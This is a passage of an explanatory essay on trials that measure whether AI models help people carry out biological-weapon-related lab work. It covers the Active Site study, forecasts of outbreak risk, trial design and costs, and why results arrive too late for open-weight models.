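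Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the Active Site study in which 25 percent of the model group and 5 percent of the internet group finished. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The estimate more than doubled, but this is still much less than the fivefold difference between the groups, because an attacker would also need a laboratory, materials and a reason to attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and its participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project.

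Measuring how much models help trained people requires a different trial. The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that novice uplift is the wrong thing to measure, because models will make experts dangerous first. The argument has some merit, since people who can already work in a laboratory have more of the skills a model can't supply and are better at spotting bad advice. But they may gain less from a model because they need less help.

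The most informative participants might be people between these extremes, such as biologists who have bench experience but have never worked with viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* raises the possibility that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Many of these participants would probably learn an unfamiliar but harmless virus technique eventually even without a model, so researchers could measure how long they take and how often they fail. A trial with whole teams would more closely resemble a weapons programme but would be much harder to run. One of the Active Site researchers, writing for METR, notes that expert teams are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

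Money is a smaller problem. The same researcher puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, less than it cost to develop one well-known written test of biological skill, but says the trial took four people more than a year. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab could provide funding. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that one of its purposes is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

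Even a well-funded trial will usually finish after the models it tests have been released. Companies released four leading models while the Active Site trial was running. The METR post therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using cheaper written tests in between. This may be good enough for a model available only through its developer, because the company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds dangerous uplift, provided it has already built them. The results would come too late for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it after release.
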